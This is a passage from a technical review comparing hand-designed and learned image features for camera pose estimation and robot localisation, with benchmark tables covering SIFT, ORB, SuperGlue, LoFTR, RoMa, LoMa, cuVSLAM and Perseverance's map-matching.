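SuperGlue and LoFTR also come in versions trained on ScanNet's indoor scenes, which did much worse, averaging 21.6 and 10.7. The outdoor versions did better even on each of the benchmark's three indoor datasets. In real basements and corridors, LoFTR scored 51.1 with outdoor training and 11.8 with indoor training.

ScanNet's images come from depth-camera scans of rooms, while the corridor pictures are photographs 6,000 pixels wide, so "indoor" poorly describes what the network learned. An engineer equipping an office robot could easily choose the indoor model for its name and get the worse one.

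LoFTR also lost far more points when a model trained indoors was tested outdoors than in the reverse case. On ScanNet, the outdoor model scored 18.0, only about 4 points below the indoor model's 22.1. On MegaDepth, where the outdoor model had trained, the indoor model scored 4.0 against the outdoor model's 52.8. The DKM version that scored 46.2 had trained on both collections, which is one reason its lead may not come entirely from dense matching. However, DKM's outdoor version scored almost as much, 45.8.

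### Learning from tourist videos

Shen and colleagues blame the narrow training data for these failures. MegaDepth has a million source photographs but only 196 scenes, most of them famous attractions. Their remedy uses ordinary videos in which people walk or drive through cities. Nobody has measured the camera's position in such videos, so a program has to create the correct matches itself:

1. Train a matcher in the usual way on the standard datasets.
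2. Take every twentieth frame of a video and match it with the frames 20, 40 and 80 places later. These pairs are easy, because the camera has moved only a little. Add matches from other methods, including RootSIFT, and remove outliers with a relative of RANSAC.
3. Chain the matches. If a point in frame A matches one in frame B, and a point within one pixel of that matches one in frame C, then A and C have a match too. Repeat this over longer and longer intervals, as long as at least 1,024 matches survive.
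4. Train a new matcher on the most distant pairs, after warping the images at random, together with the original data.

Chaining matters most because it can link frames A and C through the frames in between, even when the view has changed too much for a direct comparison to work. The new network can then learn to match A and C directly.

Fifty hours of video from 26 countries gave about 180,000 training pairs. Training on them raised SuperGlue's average from 31.2 to 34.3, LoFTR's from 33.1 to 39.1 and DKM's from 46.2 to 49.4. With a hundred hours of video, DKM reached 51.2. Without the chaining, DKM reached only 47.1 with fifty hours, slightly below the 47.4 it reached with chaining and 12.5 hours.

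Hand-designed features worked well for labelling training data. When Shen and colleagues labelled the videos with RootSIFT alone, DKM still reached 49.3, only 0.1 points less than with the full set of matchers. The variety of the scenes evidently mattered more than the quality of the matcher that labelled them.

Video training helped the newer designs considerably, but the gains were uneven. DKM improved by almost 19 points on the real aerial scenes but by little more than a point at night. The retrained SuperGlue still trailed RootSIFT on KITTI, 29.0 to 35.2, and its score at night fell from 20.9 to 18.8.

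### Which SIFT, and with which settings?

Any such comparison depends on how strong the hand-designed baseline is. In 2017 Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues, in *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted and Learned Local Features*, complained that new learned descriptors were usually compared with plain SIFT rather than its improved versions. They tested four learned descriptors against RootSIFT, a compressed RootSIFT, and DSP-SIFT, using each to build 3D models from photographs. Every learned descriptor except LIFT used SIFT's keypoints.

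DSP-SIFT, which pools histograms from several patch sizes, did best overall. From 2,364 internet photographs of the Roman Forum, the software placed 1,583 with DSP-SIFT, 1,450 with TFeat, the best learned descriptor there, and 1,407 with RootSIFT. It placed 1,434 with LIFT, even though LIFT had been trained on a model of this same site. The largest collection, 6,514 pictures of the Cornell campus in different seasons and at different times of day, was an exception. There the software placed 5,428 pictures with TFeat, 4,946 with DSP-SIFT, and only 1,986 with another learned descriptor.

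Schönberger and colleagues also found that better matching of image pairs did not reliably produce better 3D models. The learned descriptors usually found more of the correct matches than RootSIFT, but RootSIFT's models were typically about as good. A model gains little from extra matches between two images that already have plenty, and more from a few matches between images that had none.

These were small networks, and learned descriptors soon improved. Jin, Mishkin and colleagues (2020), in *Image Matching Across Wide Baselines*, tested dozens of methods on photographs of landmarks and tuned the settings for each one. The RANSAC settings mattered surprisingly much. With the values OpenCV recommended, SIFT scored 36.4 on the tuning scenes, 29% lower than with good settings. OpenCV also stopped after 1,000 random samples, and lifting that cap alone improved results by 10 to 15%.

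Each feature needs its own settings, because typical distances between descriptors vary with the kind of descriptor. Lowe's ratio threshold of 0.8 suits SIFT, but with another descriptor it may discard good matches or let through bad ones. Jin and colleagues point out that a researcher could favour one method just by choosing this threshold.

The table shows their results with up to 8,000 keypoints per image. The score is close to a pose AUC at 10 degrees. SOSNet is a learned patch descriptor like HardNet.

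| Feature | Two images | 3D models from 5 to 25 images |
|---|---|---|
| SOSNet on SIFT keypoints | 55.9 | 70.2 |
| HardNet on SIFT keypoints | 55.4 | 71.0 |
| RootSIFT | 49.3 | 67.7 |
| SIFT | 45.8 | 62.6 |
| R2D2 | 44.4 | 68.3 |
| D2-Net | 25.1 | 47.5 |
| ORB | 16.7 | 35.1 |

The best learned descriptor scored 13% higher than RootSIFT on image pairs and 5% higher on 3D models. Papers had reported learned descriptors up to 39 times better than SIFT on the older test of matching isolated patches. The seven best methods on image pairs all combined SIFT's detector with a learned descriptor, while D2-Net, which learns both, did badly. With only 2,048 keypoints per image, the gap between RootSIFT and the best method grew to 31%, because each keypoint then matters more.

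This was hardly a test outside the training domain, since HardNet had learned from pictures of a landmark too. Jin and colleagues also turned sideways photographs upright, which removed one of SIFT's advantages. But they had computed the reference poses with SIFT, which might have favoured it. To check, they recomputed the poses for one landmark with other features. With HardNet and R2D2, the poses typically changed by less than a tenth of a degree, far too little to affect the ranking.

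### Two recent comparisons that disagree

Bonilla and colleagues compared 20 matchers in 3D reconstruction, leaving each at its default settings. They used ordinary daytime videos of small outdoor places and a much harder collection with night scenes, different seasons, rotated pictures, and a mix of aerial and ground views. They count the harder collection as out-of-domain for the learned methods. The table gives the share of images that the software could place in a model.

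| Method | Ordinary places | Hard collection |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT, nearest neighbour | 63.0% | 4.7% |
| SIFT with LightGlue | 77.7% | 22.5% |
| LoFTR | 84.5% | 54.7% |
| SuperPoint with SuperGlue | 86.1% | 56.9% |
| SuperPoint with LightGlue, trained on GIM's videos | 88.7% | 68.9% |
| RoMa | 15.4% | 73.1% |

The 4.7% result understates how well SIFT can work, because nearest-neighbour matching at default settings is close to the weakest way to use it, as Jin and colleagues' experiments show. RoMa's collapse on the easy places, which Bonilla and colleagues could not explain, also suggests that default settings can make a good method perform badly. Still, SIFT with LightGlue placed only a third as many hard images as SuperPoint with a LightGlue trained on video. A better matcher clearly helps SIFT, but poor matching is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

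In *PySIFT*, Sivakumar, Rahman and Matta (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that classical SIFT outperforms its neural replacements. They wrote a version of SIFT that runs entirely on a graphics card and includes DSP-SIFT's pooling and RootSIFT's rescaling, then replaced individual parts with neural networks. On the landmark photographs collected by Jin and colleagues, their SIFT scored 51.7, compared with 46.4 when OriNet chose each keypoint's orientation and 38.7 when HardNet was the descriptor. On 804 MegaDepth pairs, the three versions scored 28.8, 25.3 and 18.9, respectively.

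The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because OriNet and HardNet date from the late 2010s and are far from today's best. Jin and colleagues had also found that HardNet performed much better than RootSIFT on photographs from the same collection. The most likely reason for the reversal is that Jin and colleagues tuned the ratio test for each descriptor, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues used one matching procedure for all of them. The new SIFT also pools over five patch sizes, while HardNet uses only one.

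Their comparison with SuperPoint has a similar problem. SuperPoint with LightGlue had the best matching accuracy on HPatches, at 97.5% against 91.9% for their SIFT. But for the two pose tests they replaced LightGlue with a ratio test "for fair comparison", and SuperPoint then scored 48.5 and 21.6, below their SIFT. This compares the descriptors fairly, but few people would use SuperPoint with a ratio test.

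The paper contradicts itself on whether LightGlue helps SIFT. It reports in one passage that LightGlue improves every accuracy measure, and in others that it has no measurable benefit. The pose scores support the second finding, since they are nearly the same with and without LightGlue (51.7 in both cases on the landmarks). Presumably a well-tuned ratio test had already provided most of the improvement that Bonilla and colleagues got from LightGlue.

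PySIFT produced exactly the same output in 100 runs on the same image, whereas networks on a graphics card often give slightly different numbers each time. This repeatability does not depend on any benchmark, and it would be useful to an engineer who has to reproduce a robot's failure in the laboratory.

### Networks that output the pose directly

PoseNet, which Alex Kendall and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a convolutional network that takes one image and outputs the camera's position and orientation without any matching. It learns from pictures of a single place, each labeled with the camera's pose, so its weights serve as the map. It is fast because it needs only one pass through the network, but adding new pictures to the map requires retraining.

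Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, explain why such networks generalise poorly. The last layer of the network is linear. Whatever the earlier layers compute, the estimated position $\hat{c}$ is therefore a weighted sum,

$$\hat{c} = c_b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\, c_j,$$

in which training fixes the vectors $c_b$ and $c_j$, and only the weights $\alpha_j$ depend on the image. The orientation follows the same pattern.

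Suppose a robot collects its training pictures while driving along a façade at a constant distance of 5 metres. Each position is a pair of numbers, the distance along the wall and the distance from it. The network can fit all the training pictures with $c_b = (0, 5)$ and vectors of the form $c_j = (x_j, 0)$. Every weighted sum then has 5 as its second number. If the robot returns at a distance of 8 metres, the network will still place it at 5 metres, however good its features are.

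A network trained on pictures taken along a line may learn to place every picture on that line, since nothing in the data rules this out. Sattler and colleagues recorded two such cases. In one, they trained networks on pictures taken while riding up an escalator and tested them on pictures from the neighbouring lane. In the other, the training pictures were taken while walking parallel to a row of façades, and the test pictures from farther away. PoseNet and a later network, MapNet, placed the test pictures on or near the training line both times. PoseNet could have represented the correct positions, because the vectors it combined to compute a position did not lie mostly along that line as MapNet's did, but it had not learned the right weights for them. Active Search, which matches RootSIFT features to a 3D model, handled both cases.

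The difference is that a matching system uses the laws of perspective to calculate where a 3D point will appear in a camera at any position, including positions from which nobody has taken a picture. A pose network has to learn this from examples. Sattler and colleagues accept that it could do so with enough of them, but few robots will have images of a building from every position.

They also compared published pose networks with a much simpler method, which uses DenseVLAD to find the most similar stored image and returns that image's pose. No network that used single images consistently beat it. *Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression* (2021) notes that networks which estimate the pose relative to a retrieved image usually do better than networks like PoseNet, because relative poses differ less between training and test data.

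A pose network also lacks the geometric check because it produces no matches for RANSAC to count. PoseNet outputs a position for any image, even one of a different city. Some later versions estimate uncertainty, but that estimate comes from the same network rather than from an independent count of consistent matches.

PoseNet's weakness comes from giving up geometry, not from using learned features. Other networks predict a 3D point for each image patch and then use RANSAC to estimate the pose. Sattler and colleagues report that these networks were more accurate than descriptor matching in small scenes, although nobody had yet made them work in large ones. Many learned robot policies have given up geometry in much the same way as PoseNet.

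### Radar and optical satellite images

Satellite images, especially radar images, are about as different from tourist photographs as anything a matcher is likely to be given. Radar images are speckled, tall buildings in them lean towards the sensor, and surfaces that look bright in daylight can look dark. Corley, Stoken and Berton (2026), in *Are Pretrained Image Matchers Good Enough for SAR-Optical Satellite Registration?*, tested 24 matchers on matching radar images to optical ones, without further training. In three scenes, people had marked 416 points that appear in both the radar and the optical image.

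RoMa and XoFTR had the smallest average error, 3.0 pixels each, compared with 4.4 for SuperPoint with LightGlue and 5.1 for LoFTR. XoFTR was trained to match ordinary images with thermal ones, so it could be expected to tolerate some change of sensor. RoMa was trained only on ordinary images. Corley and colleagues hypothesize that its DINOv2 features already work across sensors.

Three scenes is a small sample, and the researchers chose the brightness adjustment for each matcher on those same scenes. On a second collection of 600 pairs, which also includes infrared images, even the best methods were off by more than 45 pixels on average. Settings again mattered as much as the choice of matcher. The error of MASt3R, a network that reconstructs 3D shape from two images, fell 33-fold when the researchers changed how they cut the scenes into tiles.

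In this study, SIFT with LightGlue was not among the 15 best methods. SIFT with plain nearest-neighbour matching was tested only in a small retrieval task, which involved identifying the optical partner of each of 40 radar patches from about 13 candidates. It ranked the right partner first 92.5% of the time, against 10% for LoFTR and 2.5% for XoFTR. Yet all the leading methods, including SIFT, scored only 0.52 to 0.57 on how well their inlier counts separated right pairs from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. These two results are hard to reconcile, so it would be unwise to conclude from this test that SIFT works well with radar. If SIFT found hardly any inliers, for example, many candidates would tie, and the order in which the program listed them could decide the ranking.

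### More data for an old design

LoMa returns to a separate keypoint detector, descriptor and matcher. Nordström and colleagues used existing designs for all three, including LightGlue's, and trained the descriptor and matcher on 17 datasets instead of one or two. They later extended the system to handle rotated images.

HardMatch is a set of 1,000 difficult image pairs from Wikimedia Commons. Some pairs show a building by day and by night, or more than a century apart, and others combine a photograph with a drawing. People marked the matching points by hand. To score a method, a program estimates the geometry between the two images from the method's matches and checks how well the hand-marked points fit it. The older WxBS test uses the same approach.

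| Method | MegaDepth, AUC at 5° | ScanNet, AUC at 5° | WxBS | HardMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint with SuperGlue | 43.7 | 16.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 |
| LoFTR | 52.8 | 22.1 | 50.7 | 33.1 |
| MASt3R | 42.4 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 33.6 |
| RoMa | 62.6 | 31.8 | 72.6 | 48.1 |
| LoMa, largest version | 56.1 | 29.3 | 73.4 | 54.3 |

RoMa remains more precise on the two standard tests, while LoMa leads on HardMatch, which has the hardest pairs. That lead may be slightly overstated, because Nordström and colleagues selected pairs on which RoMa v2, RoMa's successor, was uncertain. MASt3R had the best ScanNet score in the table but one of the worst on HardMatch, so a standard test can be a poor predictor of performance on other tests.

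Most of LoMa's improvement came from its training data. On a separate part of HardMatch, an older system with LightGlue scored 36.3. Newer keypoints and descriptors, trained on MegaDepth alone, raised that to 42.0, and the full collection of training images raised it to 51.1. Longer training and a matcher four times as wide added less than 2 points more. The larger system was also better at locating night pictures on a map built from daytime ones. In a test in Oxford, it placed 58.9% of them within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees, compared with 44.3% for SuperPoint with SuperGlue.

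Nordström and colleagues did not include SIFT in these comparisons, so its performance relative to LoMa has to be inferred. RootSIFT and SuperGlue performed about equally on Shen and colleagues' twelve datasets, and LoMa beats SuperGlue by 18 points on HardMatch and 28 on WxBS. SIFT would probably do much worse than LoMa on image pairs like those in HardMatch and WxBS, many of which involve the changes of light and season that SIFT handles worst. The gap could be much smaller on the aerial and driving images where RootSIFT beat SuperGlue.

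## Where robots still use hand-designed features, alone or with learned ones

Many robots still use hand-designed features to match each camera image with the one before, including some with software written in the last few years. This matching, which a moving robot repeats many times a second, is much easier than the hardest matching tests, which pair pictures taken months apart or from very different positions.

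### Following corners from image to image

In SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), a robot builds a map while working out its position on it. ORB-SLAM3 is the best-known free program for doing this with cameras. According to *A Comparison of Modern General-Purpose Visual SLAM Approaches* (2021), it uses ORB features to track the camera's movement and a bag of visual words to recognise places it passed long before. If it gets lost, it starts a new map and joins it to the old one when the robot returns to a known place. *ORB-SLAM3* (2020) reports an average error of 3.5 centimetres on a drone with two cameras and motion sensors. *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) still lists it among the most widely adopted SLAM algorithms and says it runs in real time on a standard processor.

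NVIDIA's cuVSLAM is newer and runs on a graphics processor, but it also relies on fixed rules. Korovko, Slepichev and colleagues (2025), in *cuVSLAM*, explain that it looks for corners and then tracks the small patch around each one, with no descriptor at all. For a patch with brightness gradients $I_x$ and $I_y$, the standard corner measure starts from the matrix

$$A = \sum \begin{pmatrix} I_x^2 & I_x I_y \\ I_x I_y & I_y^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

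and takes its smaller eigenvalue. This is large only if the brightness changes strongly in two directions. To find how far the patch has moved by the next image, the Lucas-Kanade method solves

$$A\,d = -\sum I_t \begin{pmatrix} I_x \\ I_y \end{pmatrix},$$

where $d$ is the movement and $I_t$ the change in brightness at each pixel. At a good corner, a little noise on the right-hand side hardly changes $d$. The program starts on a shrunken image, refines the answer on larger ones, and drops any patch that no longer resembles the original.

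The method assumes that the patch has moved only slightly and looks the same as before. This is usually true for images taken a thirtieth of a second apart, but rarely for images taken in different seasons. Tracking takes only 1.8 milliseconds per pair of stereo images on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots, and uses about 2% of the graphics processor.

Korovko and colleagues compared cuVSLAM with ORB-SLAM3 and with DPVO, which uses a neural network. DPVO had the lowest rotation error, which they recommend as the main measure, on four of the five datasets they ran it on, though once by a tiny margin. It estimated distances much less accurately, but it had only one camera, which is not enough to determine them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that corner tracking is more accurate than a learned method. They give no running times for DPVO.

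A warehouse robot also needs its processor for other work, such as avoiding people. In *Industrial cuVSLAM Benchmark & Integration* (2026), Abi Hana, Amareen and colleagues tested four systems on a robot from the logistics company Idealworks. The times below come from short test drives with a Jetson Xavier, and the other figures come from a 1.7-kilometre route through a customer's factory.

| System | Time per image | Average processor load | Mean position error |
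|---|---|---|---|
| cuVSLAM | 9.4 ms | 9% | 1.57 m |
| cuVSLAM with Idealworks' mapping software | – | 19% | 0.91 m |
| ORB-SLAM3 | 60.3 ms | 52% | 1.17 m |
| RTAB-Map | 86.3 ms | – | 5.89 m |

ORB-SLAM3 was more accurate than cuVSLAM alone on this route, but Abi Hana and colleagues ranked it last for practical use because it slowed down as the map grew and sometimes crashed. They also said it lacked a mode for localisation without mapping, although *A Comparison of Modern General-Purpose Visual SLAM Approaches* states that the ORB-SLAM programs have had one since the first release. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA, so the ranking warrants some caution. The team did not test a system built around learned features.

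Corner tracking has a known weakness in warehouses, where long painted walls offer few corners. Molloy, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Line-Augmented cuVSLAM*, responded by adding a second hand-designed feature, the straight edges of racks and door frames. The weight of the lines grows as corners become scarce:

$$\lambda = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{N_p},\; \lambda_{\min},\; \lambda_{\max}\right),$$

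where $N_p$ is the number of corners still tracked, $N_{\text{ref}}$ a reference number, and the clamp keeps the result between two limits. The lines cut the average error by 38.5% on 22 indoor recordings and by 30.1% on eight simulated rooms and offices. None of these was a warehouse, so the gain there remains to be measured.

### Finding a rover on Mars

The Perseverance rover also tracks its movement by comparing successive images, but its position estimate can drift by up to 35 metres over a long drive. The rover may then stop early because it could be too close to a hazard. For the first five years, people on Earth corrected the position by matching the rover's panoramas to pictures from orbit, which could take a day or more. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover first did this matching itself in regular operations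 on 2 February 2026.

In the method that *Censible* (Nash, Dwight and colleagues, 2024) describes, the rover takes stereo pictures all around, computes the distance of each point, and assembles a view from above made of squares 25 centimetres wide. The program then applies a census transform, which replaces each square's brightness with eight bits, each recording whether one of the eight neighbouring squares is at least as bright. It slides the result across the orbital map, transformed in the same way, and looks for the position where the fewest bits differ. It ignores squares hidden behind a rock, which have no data. The bits tolerate changes in lighting in the same way as ORB's.

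On 264 panoramas from the mission, the average error was 0.36 metres and the largest was 1.07 metres. Two older methods of comparing image patches were off by more than 5 metres on over 200 of them. When Nash and colleagues removed the census transform and matched only terrain heights, the average error rose to 14 metres.

They give practical reasons for not using SIFT or deep networks. SIFT needs distinctive terrain, but the rover often crosses ground with few distinctive features. Deep networks need a lot of training data, and their size makes them hard to send over the radio link and store in the rover's memory. The census program takes up 744 kilobytes, and a map of 200 by 200 metres takes up another 250. But they tested neither SIFT nor a network, so their results don't show which method would be the most accurate.

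The computation takes 81 seconds, which is acceptable because the rover is standing still. The program runs on a smartphone processor from the mid-2010s that originally relayed messages to the Ingenuity helicopter. According to NASA JPL, this processor is more than 100 times faster than the rover's main computers, whose design is based on hardware from 1997. But it is less proven in space, so the rover runs the program several times and a main computer checks that the results agree. During testing, the team traced a repeated difference of one millimetre to about 25 damaged bits of memory. A check this strict requires a program that always gives the same output for the same input, as PySIFT does. A network can also meet this requirement, but engineers have to make sure it does.

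Another Mars project, connected to the plan to bring Perseverance's sample tubes to Earth, uses no training images. *Robust Visual Localization in Compute-Constrained Environments by Salient Edge Rendering* (2025) matches edges in the camera image to edges drawn from a simple, untextured 3D model. It reports better accuracy and robustness than other methods designed for very limited hardware.

### A camera under the robot

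Conditions are nearly ideal for SIFT when a camera mounted under a robot points straight down at a factory floor. The floor is flat, its distance from the camera hardly changes, and a ring of lamps keeps the light constant, so the image mainly shifts and rotates. Several earlier floor-localisation systems used SIFT. One of them got its best results with SIFT descriptors but used ORB in everyday operation because ORB was faster.

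*Robot Localization Using a Learned Keypoint Detector and Descriptor* (Brömmel, Brämer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks could do better on an industrial floor with coloured plastic granules. Each picture covered about 5 by 3 centimetres, and the program had to find the robot's position in an area of 144 square metres without knowing its previous position. An estimate counted as correct if it was off by no more than 10 centimetres and 20 degrees.

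| Keypoints | Descriptor | Correct positions |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT | SIFT | 32.7% |
| SIFT | Learned | 63.0% |
| Learned | Learned | 75.7% |

The descriptor alone added 30 points. SIFT might have done better with more tuning, since Brömmel and colleagues mostly kept OpenCV's default settings, whereas the networks had been trained on this same floor. SIFT was faster, taking 0.59 seconds per picture on the robot's Jetson computer, compared with 1.05 seconds for the networks.

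The learned system still relies on hand-designed methods. The team trained the first version of the descriptor on matches from SIFT, and each later version on matches from the version before it. Before the network describes a patch, a fixed rule fits an ellipse to the coloured blob and rotates the patch to line up with it, much as SIFT's orientation step would. When the team removed this rule and trained the network on randomly rotated patches instead, the share of correct positions fell from 75.7% to 61.4%.

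### Tracking with ORB, matching with a network

Lin and colleagues, who tested their method on drives in different seasons, combined both kinds of feature on purpose. Their system works in four steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, a program finds learned keypoints in pictures of the route, matches them and computes a 3D map.
2. As the robot drives, the program finds ORB keypoints in every image and matches them with those in earlier images. This gives the robot's movement and a small temporary map.
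3. The program runs the network only on selected images, called keyframes. The ORB tracking predicts the camera's position, so the program can project nearby points of the stored map into the image and search for each one close to its predicted place. It corrects the position and searches again, which usually brings in more matches.
4. It then adjusts the latest keyframes together, using both maps.

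The last step assumes that all recent keyframes have drifted by the same amount, $T_{\text{map}}$. In simplified notation, the program minimises

$$E = \sum_j \left( \sum_i \lVert z_{ij} - \pi(T_j X_i)\rVert^2 + \sum_l \lVert \hat z_{lj} - \pi(T_j T_{\text{map}} \hat X_l)\rVert^2 \right),$$

where $T_j$ is the pose of keyframe $j$ and $\pi$ projects a 3D point into the image. $X_i$ is an ORB point from the temporary map, $\hat X_l$ a learned point from the stored map, and $z_{ij}$ and $\hat z_{lj}$ are the places where the program found them in the image. Because the keyframes share one drift, matches in a single keyframe can correct them all.

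The complete system processed 22 to 29 images a second on a laptop-class Intel processor, without a graphics card. On one loop around an office area, the average error was 97 metres with ORB alone and between 2 and 9 metres with learned keypoints added.

Lin and colleagues argue that hand-designed and learned features suit different jobs. In a tunnel with a repetitive lining, a program can easily follow a corner from one image to the next, but it cannot tell that corner from hundreds of others when the robot returns from another direction. Learned keypoints tend to mark places that a program can recognise again, which are not always the easiest to follow continuously. In a parking garage, AirSLAM, a system that relies on deep learning, had average errors of 24 to 56 metres, compared with 4 to 9 metres for the hybrid system. This is only indirect evidence for the division, because the two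 systems differ in more than their choice of features.

NVIDIA's software also combines hand-designed and learned parts. According to NVIDIA, its cuVGL library, which locates a robot on a stored map, retrieves similar images with a bag of visual words. NVIDIA's *Isaac Mapping* lists SIFT as the feature type for one of the mapping tools, while NVIDIA's *Tutorial for cuVGL Localization* includes installing the learned matcher LightGlue. AnyLoc instead applies hand-designed VLAD pooling to learned features.

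### What small computers can run

The usual argument for hand-designed features is that they need less computing. Power, Zaffar and colleagues (2021) tested this argument on three cheap single-board computers in *A Benchmark Comparison of Visual Place Recognition Techniques for Resource-Constrained Embedded Platforms*. The table shows how many seconds it took to describe one image from the Gardens Point campus walks and compare it with all the stored images.

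| Method | Raspberry Pi 3 | Odroid XU4 | UP board | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOG (hand-designed) | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| CALC (small network) | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| CoHOG (hand-designed) | 10.03 | 18.44 | 1.96 | 0.34 |
| RegionVLAD (network) | 33.25 | 8.13 | 10.14 | 1.73 |
| HybridNet (network) | 20.65 | 26.21 | 24.47 | 4.80 |

Plain HOG was the fastest, but the small network CALC was faster than the hand-designed CoHOG on every machine. CALC was also the best overall at recognising places while keeping up with a moving camera. It mixes learned and hand-designed methods, because it is trained to reproduce an image's HOG description from a distorted copy of the image. Some of the longest times were partly due to the Raspberry Pi and the Odroid running short of memory and having to use their slow storage cards.

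CALC drew the most power on the Raspberry Pi and RegionVLAD the least. But RegionVLAD took 60 times as long per image, so it would almost certainly use far more of a robot's battery for each place it recognised.

Newer hardware and networks have further weakened the argument that learned features take too much computation. Lin and colleagues measured, in milliseconds, how long several learned keypoint networks took to process images of 512 by 512 pixels.

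| Network | Jetson AGX Orin, graphics processor | Intel laptop processor |
|---|---|---|
| XFeat | 4 | 11 |
| SuperPoint | 8 | 115 |
| ALIKE | 50 | 95 |
| D2-Net | 19 | 364 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that learned keypoints cannot reach 20 images a second without a graphics processor. That is true of the other three methods, but XFeat takes 11 milliseconds per image, which would allow about 90 images a second. Saving computation is therefore hardly a reason to track with ORB instead of XFeat, and the case for the hybrid depends on whether ORB tracks better. They did not run XFeat on every image to test this. On a robot with a Jetson, SuperPoint's 8 milliseconds would also fit easily between two camera images, although cuVSLAM takes only 1.8 milliseconds and leaves more of the graphics processor free for other networks.

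### Better suited, or slow to change?

Hand-designed features may have survived because they are still the better choice for some jobs, or because engineers are slow to rebuild robots that work. The newest systems best support the first explanation. The small team that began developing the Mars localiser in 2023 had no inherited system to keep and knew that deep networks were an alternative. NVIDIA sells the processors on which most neural networks run, but still chose corners for cuVSLAM. Both systems do a narrow job. cuVSLAM tracks features between images that hardly differ, and the Mars rover already knows its heading and its position to within some 30 metres. Under those conditions the wider tolerance of learned features brings little benefit, and simple rules need little computation and no training data.

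ORB-SLAM3's popularity fits the second explanation better. Its feature, ORB, dates from 2011, and researchers have adapted the program to many robots, so it is a convenient starting point whether or not ORB is the best feature. The choice of feature matters most where a robot uses ORB to locate itself on a map made in another season, because learned keypoints did much better at that task on the road. Molloy and colleagues point out that their system behaves exactly like the original cuVSLAM when the lines are switched off. Engineers who have already tested a robot have good reason to want this option, which favours adding new features over replacing existing ones.

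Changing a descriptor also means rebuilding every stored map, since a program cannot compare SIFT vectors with SuperPoint's. Maps are hard to maintain even without such a change. *The ReSWARM Microgravity Flight Experiments* (2023) reports that Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station, often had to work with a distorted or outdated map. Robots in service do get new software, though, as Astrobee did in 2021 with a new system for combining its camera and motion measurements.

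On the factory floor, SIFT was clearly less accurate than the networks, but it may still be more practical at first. Brömmel and colleagues used a motion-capture system to record their map and training data, and they designed the learned detector for one particular floor. A company with a different floor would have to adapt and retrain the networks, but it could try SIFT the same day.
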